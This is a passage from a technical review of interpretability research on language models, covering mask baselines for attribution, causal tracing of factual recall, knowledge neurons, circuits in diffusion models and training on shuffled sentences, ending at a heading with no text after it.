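Masked diffusion models train at every masking rate, so they seem to avoid the problem of strange inputs without special fine-tuning. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make this argument for Steerling-8B, a diffusion model from the company Guide Labs, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which shares an author, Andreas Madsen, with the work on masked fine-tuning. They argue that the model learns during training to treat the mask as "no information at this position". Steerling's version of integrated gradients therefore starts from the mask's vector instead of zeros or padding symbols, which models never learn to treat as a missing word.

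The mask is a better starting point than zeros, but the paper wrongly describes every state on the path from mask to word as one the model was trained on. Only the two ends qualify, because halfway along, for example, the input is the average of the vectors for the mask and a word such as *quack*, and no training text produces such an average.

Familiar inputs are not enough to meet the paper's own definition of faithfulness, which also requires an explanation's scores to predict what happens when someone changes the input. A direct test would compare each word's score with the fall in the output when a mask replaces that word. The four interpretability metrics that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues define and track as the model grows all concern concepts, meaning topics that people can recognise. They measure whether the model detects the right concepts, how far its labelled and unlabelled concepts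 overlap, how much of the output passes through them, and whether each concept points to related words. Good results on these metrics do not show whether the scores for input words are faithful.

In *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, Aswal and Hudelot (2026) also start from masks, using a smaller model called DiffuGPT-M. They calculate scores for each layer and each generation step by comparing the model's internal states when the prompt is visible and when it is fully masked. In one experiment, the model had to choose between two answers by following a chain of facts. When it succeeded, words on the correct chain received more of the credit than a random selection of facts would have. This is encouraging, but it mainly shows that the scores are higher for the facts a person would use.

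As in ordinary integrated gradients, the scores add up to a total, which here is the effect of showing the prompt. Aswal and Hudelot call this an exact decomposition, but a word's score need not match the effect of hiding that word. If either of two clues is enough to raise the output by 2 points, the method may assign each a score of 1 point, even though hiding only one would not change the output. It is easier to accept their more modest recommendation to use the method as a low-compute first check before experiments that intervene on the network.

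There is also evidence that adding masks can affect predictions, even in models trained on them. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) gave diffusion models short word puzzles, such as picking the adjective from three options. The prompt contained 10 relevant examples mixed with 40 irrelevant ones. They added extra masks after the answer blank and scored only the answer. LLaDA's accuracy fell steadily as they added masks. Accuracy fell less for Dream, a diffusion model that started from the weights of an autoregressive one, but it still dropped 6 to 8 points with about 20 extra masks.

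These masks were added without replacing any words, so the experiment doesn't directly test masks as a baseline for explanations. It does show that a mask can affect a prediction without hiding any information, so when a tester replaces a word with a mask, some of the change may come from the mask itself. Comparing with an equal number of random masks helps separate this effect from the effect of hiding the word, but a single importance score doesn't include that comparison. Piskorz and colleagues substantially reduced the distraction by training models to give the same predictions however many masks follow, so it isn't inherent to diffusion models.

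Some researchers extend the assumption to language models in general. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) replaces words with a mask token, as in "He is a [MASK] hand" for "He is a green hand", and asserts that this doesn't make the input unfamiliar to the model. RoBERTa models fine-tuned in the ordinary way have failed on masked text, so this claim needs to be checked for each model.

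Even if masks were neutral, erasing words would show only which words a prediction depends on, not how the model uses them. An explanation that names *keys* as the reason for predicting *are* would pass this test whether the model applies the subject-verb agreement rule or has only learned that the two words often occur together.

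## Correct answers reached by different routes

A model that continues "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with *Sweden* may have stored her birthplace or predicted the country from her Swedish-sounding name. An erasure test may not distinguish these cases, since both depend on the name. Causal tracing tests the network's internal states instead.

### Tracing one fact through the network

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed the procedure on GPT-2 XL, an autoregressive model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. To trace the prediction *Seattle* in "The Space Needle is in downtown ____", the experimenter runs the model in three ways:

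1. In the clean run, the model reads the intact sentence. The experimenter saves the vector at every position and layer and records the probability of *Seattle*.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the input vectors for *Space Needle*, with three times the standard deviation of the model's word vectors. The model loses much of the information about the subject, and the probability of *Seattle* falls.
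3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts back one saved vector, for instance the one at *Needle* in layer 15. The later layers then compute as usual. Repeating this run for every position and layer gives a map of the states that matter.

If $o$ is the predicted word and $h$ the restored state, the total effect and the indirect effect are

$$\mathrm{TE} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{noised}}(o), \qquad \mathrm{IE}_h = P_{\text{restored } h}(o) - P_{\text{noised}}(o)$$

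Suppose *Seattle* has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.10 with noise and 0.35 after the experimenter restores one state. The total effect is 0.50 and the indirect effect is 0.25, so restoring that state recovers half of the lost probability.

Over 1,000 sentences, noise lowered the average probability of the correct word from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring late-layer states at the last word before the blank recovered much of the loss, as expected, because the model computes its prediction there. The new finding was that restoring a single state in layer 15 at the last token of the subject (*Needle* in the example) also recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of the loss.

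Each layer contains an attention component, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Restoring the output of feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token, in runs of about ten layers, recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention output the same way recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about the subject when the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the blank.

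GPT-2 XL processes text from left to right, so at *Needle* it has not yet processed "is in downtown". Anything the middle layers add there must therefore be general information about the Space Needle, and later layers select the city from it. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar account, in which early feed-forward blocks add many of the subject's attributes to its vector before the model extracts the relevant one.

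The size of the middle-layer peak depends on how the experimenter damages the input. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, instead of adding noise. In GPT-2 XL, the peak around layer 16 was two to five times higher with noise, and it no longer stood out when they replaced the subject. They suspect that noise gives the network inputs unlike its training data, which is also a concern with masks in erasure tests, though they don't call the noise results illusory.

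The peak also doesn't reliably identify one layer as the place where a fact is stored. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris pointed to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports that tracing results don't help in choosing which layer's weights to edit to replace a stored fact. A peak is stronger evidence that a prediction depends on information passing through a region of the network than that the fact is stored in the weights there.

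### Four kinds of completion

Meng and colleagues averaged only over sentences that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, and counted these as known facts. But one trace in their appendix had no decisive feed-forward blocks at the subject, and the model's answer that a musician played the piano seemed to be a guess based on the word *performing*.

In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) suspected that such averages mix several processes. They built separate datasets for four kinds of completion, using GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2, another autoregressive model. The examples below are from GPT-2 XL.

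| Kind | Prompt and prediction | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | "Benjamin later joined a number of" *other* | A Wikipedia sentence that doesn't continue with a name or number |
| Guesswork | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" *Russia* (correct: Berlin) | A suitable type of answer, but only with one wording; little-known subject |
| Heuristics | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" *Japan* | The same answer with at least five wordings; invented subject; one kind of cue |
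| Exact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" *Singapore* | The same correct answer with at least five wordings; well-known subject; no cue found |

Three criteria separate the four kinds. First, the completion must state a fact of the right type, such as a place after "was born in", which excludes generic text. Second, the prediction must be confident, which the researchers defined as the same answer appearing among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases from ParaRel. They counted an answer that appeared with only one wording as a guess.

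The last criterion is whether the model relied on a heuristic. Two filters, adapted from Poerner and colleagues' tests, check whether the subject's name contains or suggests the answer. A third replaces the subject with *he*, *she* or *it* and checks whether the answer is still among the model's top ten predictions.

These filters can find a cue without showing that the model used it, so the researchers also estimated what the model could have memorised. For the heuristic cases, they used a name generator and discarded any name that matched a Wikidata entry. GPT-2 XL can't have stored the citizenship of an invented person, so a confident answer must come from something else. For exact recall, they required subjects with more than 1,000 Wikipedia page views, because models are more likely to have memorised facts about popular subjects.

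Saynova and colleagues then checked 1,209 correct completions from CounterFact, the dataset behind the 2022 tracing result. Their filters flagged 510 as probably based on heuristics, 335 because of the template, 155 because of a name and 20 because of both. Another test found 365 completions, including 172 of those 510, about subjects with too few page views for the model to have plausibly memorised the facts. Only 478, or 40 percent, had a popular subject and no detected cue. Some of these may be guesses, which the researchers couldn't check for because CounterFact has only one wording per fact.

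The figure of 510 probably overstates how often GPT-2 XL used a heuristic, since 338 of those completions concern popular subjects whose facts it may also have stored. But the template filter does find real cases. It flagged 18 of the 22 completions in which adding noise to the subject made the predicted word more probable. Other items could be completed almost without the subject, such as "professionally plays the sport of ice ____". Eight items contained *not*, including "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the ____", where *French* counted as correct.

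### Separate traces and a misleading average

The researchers traced 1,000 completions of each kind and divided each indirect effect by the total effect. Only exact recall produced a clear peak in the middle-layer feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token. For generic text and guesswork, the late layers at the last word of the prompt mattered most. No position was decisive for the heuristic cases, but the subject's last token mattered more than it did for generic text. Both Llama 2 models gave similar results.

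The researchers next combined 330 cases of exact recall, 340 of heuristics and 330 of guesswork. The average again had its peak in the middle layers at the subject's last token, even though 67 percent of the completions came from groups without that pattern. Simple arithmetic makes this possible. Suppose restoring the middle layers recovers 30 percent of the lost prediction in exact recall and 3 percent in everything else. The mixture then averages

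$$\frac{330 \times 30 + 670 \times 3}{1000} \approx 12 \text{ percent}$$

which still stands out if other sites average 3 or 4.

Averaging raw probabilities, as Meng and colleagues did, can strengthen the illusion. Restoring half the loss adds 0.40 to the total for a prediction that fell from 0.90 to 0.10, but only 0.02 for one that fell from 0.05 to 0.01. Confident predictions therefore dominate the average, and the most confident ones tend to come from exact recall. Saynova and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the 2022 result came from a mixture. Their exact-recall cases support the original hypothesis about middle-layer blocks, but also show that it doesn't describe every correct completion.

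A second intervention, attention knockout, stops the last position from attending to chosen words in several neighbouring layers. Cutting attention to the subject lowered the probability of the prediction by about 80 percent for exact recall, 40 percent for guesswork and 7 percent for generic text. Geva and colleagues had found that it fell by 60 percent on correct completions from CounterFact, roughly what averaging exact recall and guesswork would give.

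The probability did not fall at all for heuristics, which is odd because a guess based on a Japanese-sounding name should depend on the name. This is partly because the group mixes two shortcuts. Cutting attention to the subject made the answer more probable when the template had suggested it, and slightly less probable when the name had. That fall is still smaller than a name heuristic should produce. Information about the name may reach the last position through other words or through layers where the researchers left attention intact, as happened with grammatical number in BERT.

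Saynova and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could identify the kind of completion from the traces. They trained a neural network with 50 hidden units on the indirect effects at the subject's first and last tokens and the last word of the prompt. Its accuracy on new prompts was 0.72 for GPT-2 XL, 0.78 for the smaller Llama 2 and 0.74 for the larger one, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

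Generic text was the easiest category. For GPT-2 XL, the classifier recognised 227 of 250 generic completions but only 180 of 250 cases of exact recall, and it labelled 52 of those recall cases as heuristics. This is the most important error for anyone who wants to know whether a correct answer came from a stored fact. The score may also be somewhat too high, because GPT-2 XL's exact-recall prompts cover only 191 different facts. If the researchers split the prompts at random, many facts in the test set also appeared in the training set with different wording.

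### What follows for accuracy

The researchers selected only correct completions for the set of 1,209 from CounterFact, but at most 40 percent of these pass the tests for exact recall that the researchers could apply. Accuracy therefore doesn't show which process produced an answer. When researchers use accuracy to choose what to explain, they get an average over all the correct answers, which may describe a minority of them well and the rest badly. Sorting the answers before tracing them is a clear improvement.

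The new datasets don't compare correct recall with correct guessing. Every exact-recall completion is correct, but the heuristic cases concern invented people, for whom no answer is correct. The groups also differ in whether the subject exists and how often it appears in training text, so a classifier might detect those differences instead of the process behind the prediction. A closer comparison would set correct answers about obscure real people whose names fit their countries beside correct answers about well-known people with misleading names.

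The categories also use proxies, with page views standing in for what a model has memorised and five matching answers for confidence. A heuristic can produce answers that are just as stable. The filters also miss some cues. GPT-2 XL made 1,771 confident predictions about invented subjects that no filter flagged, such as *philosophy* for "Nina Schopenhauer", presumably because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer. The researchers excluded these cases from the heuristic group, but a similar undetected cue could put a real person's answer in the exact-recall group.

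The main traces use high-probability predictions. The last word of the prompt mattered more for low-probability predictions, which suggests that some of the contrast between groups reflects the model's confidence. Nearly all the prompts begin with the subject, and they cover only seven relations.

### Newer models and encoders

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later study of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, finds that wrong answers can have the same internal trace as correct recall. In one of its examples, a model that associates Barack Obama with Chicago wrongly gives the city as his birthplace. The same association could lead to a correct answer to another question, such as where he taught law. The researchers blocked attention to the subject and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the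 change exceeded the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

Associated errors and correct answers depended on nearly the same internal states. The sorting method guarantees some of this similarity, but the similarity also appeared when the researchers damaged the states directly, a test they had not used for sorting. Existing methods for detecting false answers scored 0.48 to 0.69 on Llama's associated errors and 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether the answer is true.

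This makes the exact-recall trace harder to interpret. The trace may indicate a strong association with a familiar subject, whether or not the model has stored the fact being tested. The problem remains for popular subjects, since associated errors rose from 1 percent of answers about the least popular subjects to 14 percent for the most popular. Cheang and colleagues also kept all correct answers in one group, although some must fall below the average they used to sort the errors. Those answers may rely less on the subject and more on the template.

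The location of the peak also varies between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) confirmed the role of early feed-forward blocks in GPT and Llama models, but found that attention in the early layers contributed more in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. A missing feed-forward peak therefore does not prove that a model guessed. For each model they used 100 correctly completed sentences from CounterFact without sorting them by the process that produced the answer, so the difference between models could partly reflect a different mix of processes.

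Saynova and colleagues left encoder models to future work. The closest evidence comes from *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), which traced mT5, a model with an encoder that reads the whole input and a decoder that writes the answer. Restoring feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token helped in every encoder layer, not just the middle ones. The effect also appeared in EuroLLM but not in XGLM, both autoregressive models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) locates a similar site in the early to middle layers of masked diffusion models. Fierro and colleagues again kept only correct completions without separating recall from heuristics, so whether the four kinds of prediction leave different traces in an encoder remains untested.

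## Tracing a masked prediction inside the model

The best-known attempt to find where BERT stores a fact, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021), looks at single neurons instead of whole layers. These neurons are in the model's feed-forward blocks. In the smaller BERT, the first half of each block computes 3,072 numbers from the vector at a position, and the second half uses those numbers as weights to add up 3,072 learned vectors. Each number is the activation of one neuron. A neuron that becomes active when the masked word is Ireland's capital could, through its learned vector, make *Dublin* more probable. The smaller BERT has twelve of these blocks, so it has 36,864 neurons at every position.

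### Scoring the neurons behind a fact

Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to score the neurons at the masked position in sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ____". They varied one neuron's activation at a time instead of the vectors for the input words. Let $P(w)$ be the probability of the correct answer when a neuron has activation $w$, and let $\bar{w}$ be its normal activation. Because only one neuron changes, its score equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, which is how much the answer's probability drops when the neuron is switched off. If *Dublin* has a probability of 0.40 normally and 0.34 with the neuron off, the neuron scores 0.06.

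Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the best one. They then compared paraphrases of the same fact from ParaRel and dropped any neuron that didn't recur in most of them, using an initial threshold of about 70 percent. Across 27,738 facts, this left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. The number is small partly because the researchers adjusted the threshold for each relation until the average fell between two and five.

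Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31 percent. These are relative changes, so a probability of 0.40 would fall to about 0.28. The same interventions had almost no effect on neurons chosen only for their high activation. Setting those to zero lowered the probability by 1.5 percent, and doubling their activation lowered it by 1.3 percent.

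The fall in probability is weak evidence that the neurons store the fact, since the method selects neurons whose removal lowers that probability. Two other results depend less on the selection method. Pairs of facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 neurons, compared with 0.09 for pairs with different relations. In sentences from the web, the neurons for Ireland's capital responded most to statements that Dublin is the capital, and much less to a sentence calling it Ireland's most iconic destination. The missing word was *Dublin* in both cases, so the neurons' response depended on more than the missing word.

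### Neurons for *this* and *those*

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same procedure to grammar in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They used 1,000 pairs of sentences in which BERT must predict a determiner that agrees with a noun, such as *those* instead of *that* in "Carl cures ____ horses". One neuron scored highly for both *this* and *that*, and another for both *these* and *those*. Switching them off changed the model's probabilities, as it had for facts.

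Dai and colleagues expected some high-scoring neurons to carry grammatical information and used the paraphrases to filter those out. The filter removes neurons that depend on one wording, but it can't separate a fact from a grammatical pattern that holds in every wording. Still, a method that finds what causes a prediction should also work on grammatical predictions, so this result alone doesn't rule out that the factual neurons store facts.

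The behaviour of edited models is a stronger objection. Niu and colleagues found that changing the neurons' activations shifted probabilities but had little effect on which answer ranked first. They also tested ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for changing a fact by rewriting feed-forward weights. If an edit makes the model name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model should also name Canada as the country whose capital is Rome. If an edit changes the model's answer about what treats a toothache, it should also change the answer about what treats tooth pain. ROME failed both tests. Niu and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge, though people can often interpret these patterns.

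The symmetry test may be too strict for judging knowledge neurons. Autoregressive models that learn "A is B" in ordinary training often can't answer the reverse question either, so an edited fact may behave much like any other fact in the model. The failure on synonyms is stronger evidence against knowledge neurons, because it suggests that the edit changed a link between particular words. Whether the model uses that link when the same question is worded differently matters more for explaining a prediction than whether we call the link knowledge.

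### Tracing with masks in place of noise

Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, a preprint from October 2026, took up that question with LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. They adapted causal tracing by damaging the input with masks instead of random noise. The clean input hides only the answer, as in "The Space Needle is in downtown ____". The damaged input hides *Space Needle* as well. Guo and colleagues also divided the indirect effect by the total effect, so for a correct answer $o$ it is

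$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}}(o) - p_{\text{damaged}}(o)}{p_{\text{clean}}(o) - p_{\text{damaged}}(o)}$$

A value of 1 means that the restored state brings back the whole prediction.

Masks are familiar input for a diffusion model, but hiding the subject also increases the share of masked words in the sentence. *Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, July 2026 preprint) found that much smaller diffusion models compute this share, and that altering its internal representation changes how certain their predictions are. Some of the drop in probability may therefore be due to the extra masks rather than the missing name.

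The table shows how much LLaDA's prediction recovered when Guo and colleagues restored different parts of the early network at the subject's position. Layer numbering starts at 0.

| Restored part | Indirect effect |
|---|---|
| Layers 0 to 8, complete | 0.936 |
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.238 |
| Feed-forward block in layer 0 | −0.015 |
| Feed-forward blocks in layers 1 to 8 | 0.781 |
| Attention in layer 0 and feed-forward blocks in layers 1 to 8 | 0.943 |

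Attention in the first layer and the next eight feed-forward blocks therefore account for nearly all of the effect. The restored feed-forward outputs come from the clean run and already reflect the first layer's attention, so the 0.781 doesn't show that the feed-forward blocks work without it.

A high indirect effect also doesn't show where the model retrieves the fact. Restoring layers 18 to 25 at the subject brought back the whole prediction too, because the clean states already contain the result by then. Guo and colleagues separated the effects of the early and late layers by restoring one group while keeping the other at its damaged values. Restoring the late layers still recovered the whole prediction when the early ones stayed damaged, but restoring the early layers recovered only 0.019 when the late ones stayed damaged. This is consistent with the early layers retrieving the fact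 and the late layers carrying it towards the blank.

All these traces start with the answer fully masked and the rest of the sentence visible. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah found in *Steering Without Breaking* (preprint, May 2026) that properties such as topic and sentiment settle at different steps, so the traces may not describe other stages of writing.

### The question merges with the name

To find out what the first layer's attention contributes, Guo and colleagues let the subject's tokens attend to only one part of the sentence at a time. When these tokens could attend only to the words that express the relation (*is in downtown*), 84 percent of the layer's effect remained. When they could attend only to each other, 21 percent remained, and when they could attend only to the blank, none did. The standard error of the 84 percent figure is large enough that the true share could be anywhere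 from about half to all of the effect.

By the second layer, then, the vector at *Needle* reflects both the building and which fact about it is missing from the sentence. This can't happen in GPT-2 XL, which processes *Needle* before the rest of the sentence. The same pattern appeared in Dream, and in LLaDA when the researchers showed the answer and hid the subject.

An experiment on Dream by Guo and colleagues supports the idea more directly. They used the vector at an entity's name to search for matching facts, with four facts about each entity to choose from. For questions about one entity, the search returned the right fact 54 percent of the time. After they removed the information that the first layer's attention had carried over from the relation's wording, this fell to 27 percent, close to the chance level of 25. Removing a comparable amount of information from random other words did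 not reduce accuracy. When they substituted the information from a different question about the same entity, the search returned the fact for that question 56 percent of the time, up from 15 percent.

This could explain why a model's answer changes with the phrasing. "Seinfeld originally aired on ____" and "Seinfeld premiered on ____" would produce different vectors at *Seinfeld*, and the feed-forward blocks might retrieve the right TV network from only one of them. BERT also reads in both directions, so the same effect could cause its inconsistent answers on ParaRel, although Guo and colleagues did not trace BERT. It can't fully explain such failures, because autoregressive models also change their answers with the wording, even when the subject comes first.

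### Editing as a check on the explanation

If the explanation is right, an edit fitted to one sentence should often fail on other versions of the question, and fitting it to many versions should help. Guo and colleagues tested this by changing the weights of an early feed-forward block to install a false statement, such as "The capital of England is Paris". They then used reverse questions, which give *Paris* and ask for the country. The model passes if it ranks *England* above *France*. The table shows the percentage of reverse questions that each model passed.

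| Edit | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 20.3 |
| From subject to answer only | 22.5 | 20.1 |
| In both directions | 42.0 | 73.0 |
| In both directions, with parts of the relation's wording masked | 63.2 | 83.6 |

LLaDA's score rose from 22.4 to 63.2 percent only when the edit explicitly added the reverse association. Editing the forward direction alone did not change the score. The explanation predicts this failure, because the model builds the vector for a reverse question at a different name, but any account in which the model stores its associations in one direction also predicts it.

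The last row is a better test because it varies how much of the relation's wording the edit depends on. With the number of examples held equal, the score on LLaDA was 63.8 percent, so the 21-point gain did not come from fitting the edit to more examples.

Guo and colleagues also measured how strongly a question activated the edit, on a scale where the average input used to fit the edit scores 1. Masking parts of the wording raised activation only slightly for reverse questions, from 0.56 to 0.61. For paraphrased questions, activation barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.62, while accuracy rose from 65 to 85 percent. These results fit less well with the explanation that the edit had been failing because reworded questions didn't activate it enough. If that were the reason, activation should have risen much more. The researchers attribute most of the improvement on paraphrases to what the edit writes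 into the network once it is active.

Forced-choice tests also make the edited model look better than it is. When LLaDA answered ordinary questions in its own words, 32.5 percent of the answers that had been wrong before editing became at least partly correct.

Even if an edit worked every time, it would not confirm that the model stores the fact where the edit was made. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* lists knowledge neurons among many findings that researchers validated by editing the part they had located. Such an experiment does not show whether edits succeed in proportion to the traced effect, whether the edit must be made in that part, or whether it would work better elsewhere. For example, changing a late layer could make a model answer *England* regardless of what the early layers had retrieved.

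These edits therefore need to be compared with edits elsewhere in the network, but Guo and colleagues report edits only in the early layers. According to them, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found that edits work best at the site that tracing identifies. That is better evidence for the location than their own success rate, and it differs from the earlier result that tracing was no guide to the best layer to edit. Tracing may be a better guide to where to edit in diffusion models, but two studies with different methods can't settle that.

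### A circuit that copies in both directions

Some researchers look for a whole circuit, a small set of connected parts that produces a particular behaviour. The parts are usually feed-forward blocks and attention heads, the separate units within a layer's attention. Catruna and Radoi looked for the circuit behind induction, in which a model finds an earlier copy of the surrounding words and repeats the word that appeared there. They trained small attention-only diffusion models and tested them on 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 tokens. Because the tokens were random, the models could not use grammar or facts to fill a blank.

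In models with two layers, the repetition made the correct token about 60 times as probable, whether the visible copy came before or after the blank. One head in the first layer passes on the token to the left of the blank, and another passes on the token to its right. Heads in the second layer use these two tokens to find the matching place in the other copy and raise the probability of the token there.

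Catruna and Radoi also gave the model conflicting evidence. One passage matched the blank's left neighbour and supported answer A, and another matched its right neighbour and supported answer B. The model gave the two answers nearly equal probabilities. Removing the head for the left neighbour moved the prediction towards B, and removing the head for the right neighbour moved it towards A. They found the same organisation in all six models they analysed. This account of a masked prediction is unusually complete, but the task was very simple and the models had at most three layers.

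### Circuits before and after conversion

In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, a preprint first posted in January, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compared two models with the autoregressive models they were made from: Dream with Qwen2.5-7B, and DiffuLLaMA with LLaMA-2-7B. For each task, they ranked each model's connections by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 1,000. They used only questions that both models in a pair had answered correctly.

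In one task, the model completes a short story with the right person's name, which it can work out from the preceding text. On this task, Qwen and Dream shared about 320 of their top 1,000 connections. On Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, they shared only about 16, and the average layer of the important parts, weighted by their estimated effect, moved from 16.5 in Qwen to 4.8 in Dream. The LLaMA pair showed a similar shift, from 17.1 to 5.3.

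Two related models can give the same correct answers on Countdown while relying mostly on different connections. The shift towards early layers is the firmer result, because it also appeared in both pairs when the models filled in a missing phrase, and it held when the researchers kept fewer connections. The overlap figures follow a less clear pattern, since Qwen and Dream shared more connections on the missing-phrase task than on the names task. Conversion changed both the training text and the objective, so the study can't show which of them moved the computation.

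### How far to trust a circuit

A circuit explains how a model does a task only if it recurs from one example to the next and differs from the circuits for other tasks. In the May preprint *How much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested both properties in five autoregressive models on six tasks, including addition and science questions. For each example, they kept the highest-ranked tenth of the network's parts, then built a circuit for the task from the parts kept in at least half of the examples.

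| Circuit made of | Typical share of an example's circuit that recurs | Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and feed-forward blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The last column compares the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the average damage from removing the other five tasks' circuits. Circuits of heads and blocks recur reliably, but they are largely the same for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of which were feed-forward blocks. A trace that implicates feed-forward blocks in recalling a fact is therefore weak evidence about fact recall until it is compared with traces from other tasks.

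Neurons are more specific, but few recur across the examples of a task. Dai and colleagues looked for neurons that recur across paraphrases of one fact, so their findings are consistent with this. In their results, two facts with the same relation share only about one neuron in four.

The circuit found also depends on the method. Li and Subramani ranked the model's parts with two methods, and the two circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. One of the methods gave circuits for different tasks that overlapped by 0.56. Kong and colleagues used that method too, though on connections instead of whole parts, so a low overlap between two of their models is hard to interpret without knowing how much the method affects the overlap.

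### Clear mechanisms and prediction scores

None of these studies measures whether models with clearer mechanisms fill in more masked words correctly. Kong and colleagues could not have found such a relationship, because they analysed only questions that both models got right. Li and Subramani followed one autoregressive model, OLMo-2-1B, and found that its circuits recurred less reliably later in training than near the start. The model's accuracy on their tasks stayed around chance for most of training, so this decline can't be compared with a rise in accuracy.

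Catruna and Radoi trained autoregressive and diffusion models with the same architecture on the same text. The two-layer diffusion models had a perplexity of 117.5, compared with 64.5 for the autoregressive ones. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The diffusion figure is an upper bound, so the true gap may be smaller. The diffusion models nevertheless copied better when they could see both sides of the blank. Evidently, a model can have a clear and effective circuit for one kind of prediction and still predict ordinary text poorly.

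## Retraining experiments: whether the score follows what is learned

Switching off part of a trained network can show that this network depends on that part, but not that a model needs the part to learn the task, because a network trained without it might have learned the task another way. To test that, researchers have to change the training and compare the resulting models. They can then check whether the masked-word score changes along with what a model has learned.

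### Training on shuffled sentences

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained RoBERTa models on sentences with their words in random order. The shuffled text still showed which words tend to occur in the same sentence, but no word stayed in its original position. In milder versions, they kept groups of two, three or four neighbouring words together and shuffled the groups. For a baseline, they drew words at random from the whole collection of text according to their frequency, which also removed information about which words occur together. Each model had 125 million parameters, and the researchers trained each version three times.

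They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary sentences for several tasks. In one of these, PAWS, the model decides whether two sentences made of nearly the same words have the same meaning. For "the cat chased the dog" and "the dog chased the cat", the correct answer is no. The table shows percent accuracy on PAWS, on a probe for whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and on two masked agreement tests, in which the model chooses between two verb forms.

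| Training text | PAWS | Subject-number probe | Agreement, Wikipedia | Agreement, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal order | 94.5 | 85.1 | 91.2 | 88.1 |
| Groups of four shuffled | 94.3 | 85.7 | 66.9 | 70.7 |
| Single words shuffled | 89.7 | 83.5 | 59.0 | 70.7 |
| Random words | 58.6 | 71.3 | 65.4 | 50.1 |

Across the tasks scored by accuracy, the model trained on fully shuffled sentences was on average only 3.3 points worse than the ordinary model. On the Wikipedia agreement test, it scored 59 percent, which is 32 points below the ordinary model and close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Differences among the lower scores on this test mean little, since even the random-word baseline got 65 percent, with wide variation.

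The probes largely did not detect the damage. Another probe, trained to recover dependency trees from the models' vectors, attached 87 percent of words correctly for the ordinary model and 79 percent for the fully shuffled one. But it also reached 80 percent with the random-word baseline, which was never trained on a real sentence, so the probe must have learned much of the task by itself.

Fine-tuning partly explains why the loss on later tasks was small, because it gave the shuffled models a chance to learn about word order from normal sentences. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning sentences as well, the ordinary model's accuracy on normal PAWS sentences dropped from 94.5 to 72.0 percent. Other tasks depend little on word order. On a test of whether a sentence answers a question, the same change lowered the ordinary model's score by only about three points.

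The researchers concluded that masked-word training succeeds mostly because models learn which words occur together. This reasonably explains accuracy after fine-tuning, but not the masked predictions themselves. Perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles rose steadily as the shuffling became more thorough, so the masked-word score got worse along with agreement, while accuracy after fine-tuning hardly changed. The rise in perplexity doesn't show that the models lacked grammar in particular, since shuffling also breaks up names and set phrases.

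### How word order survived the shuffling

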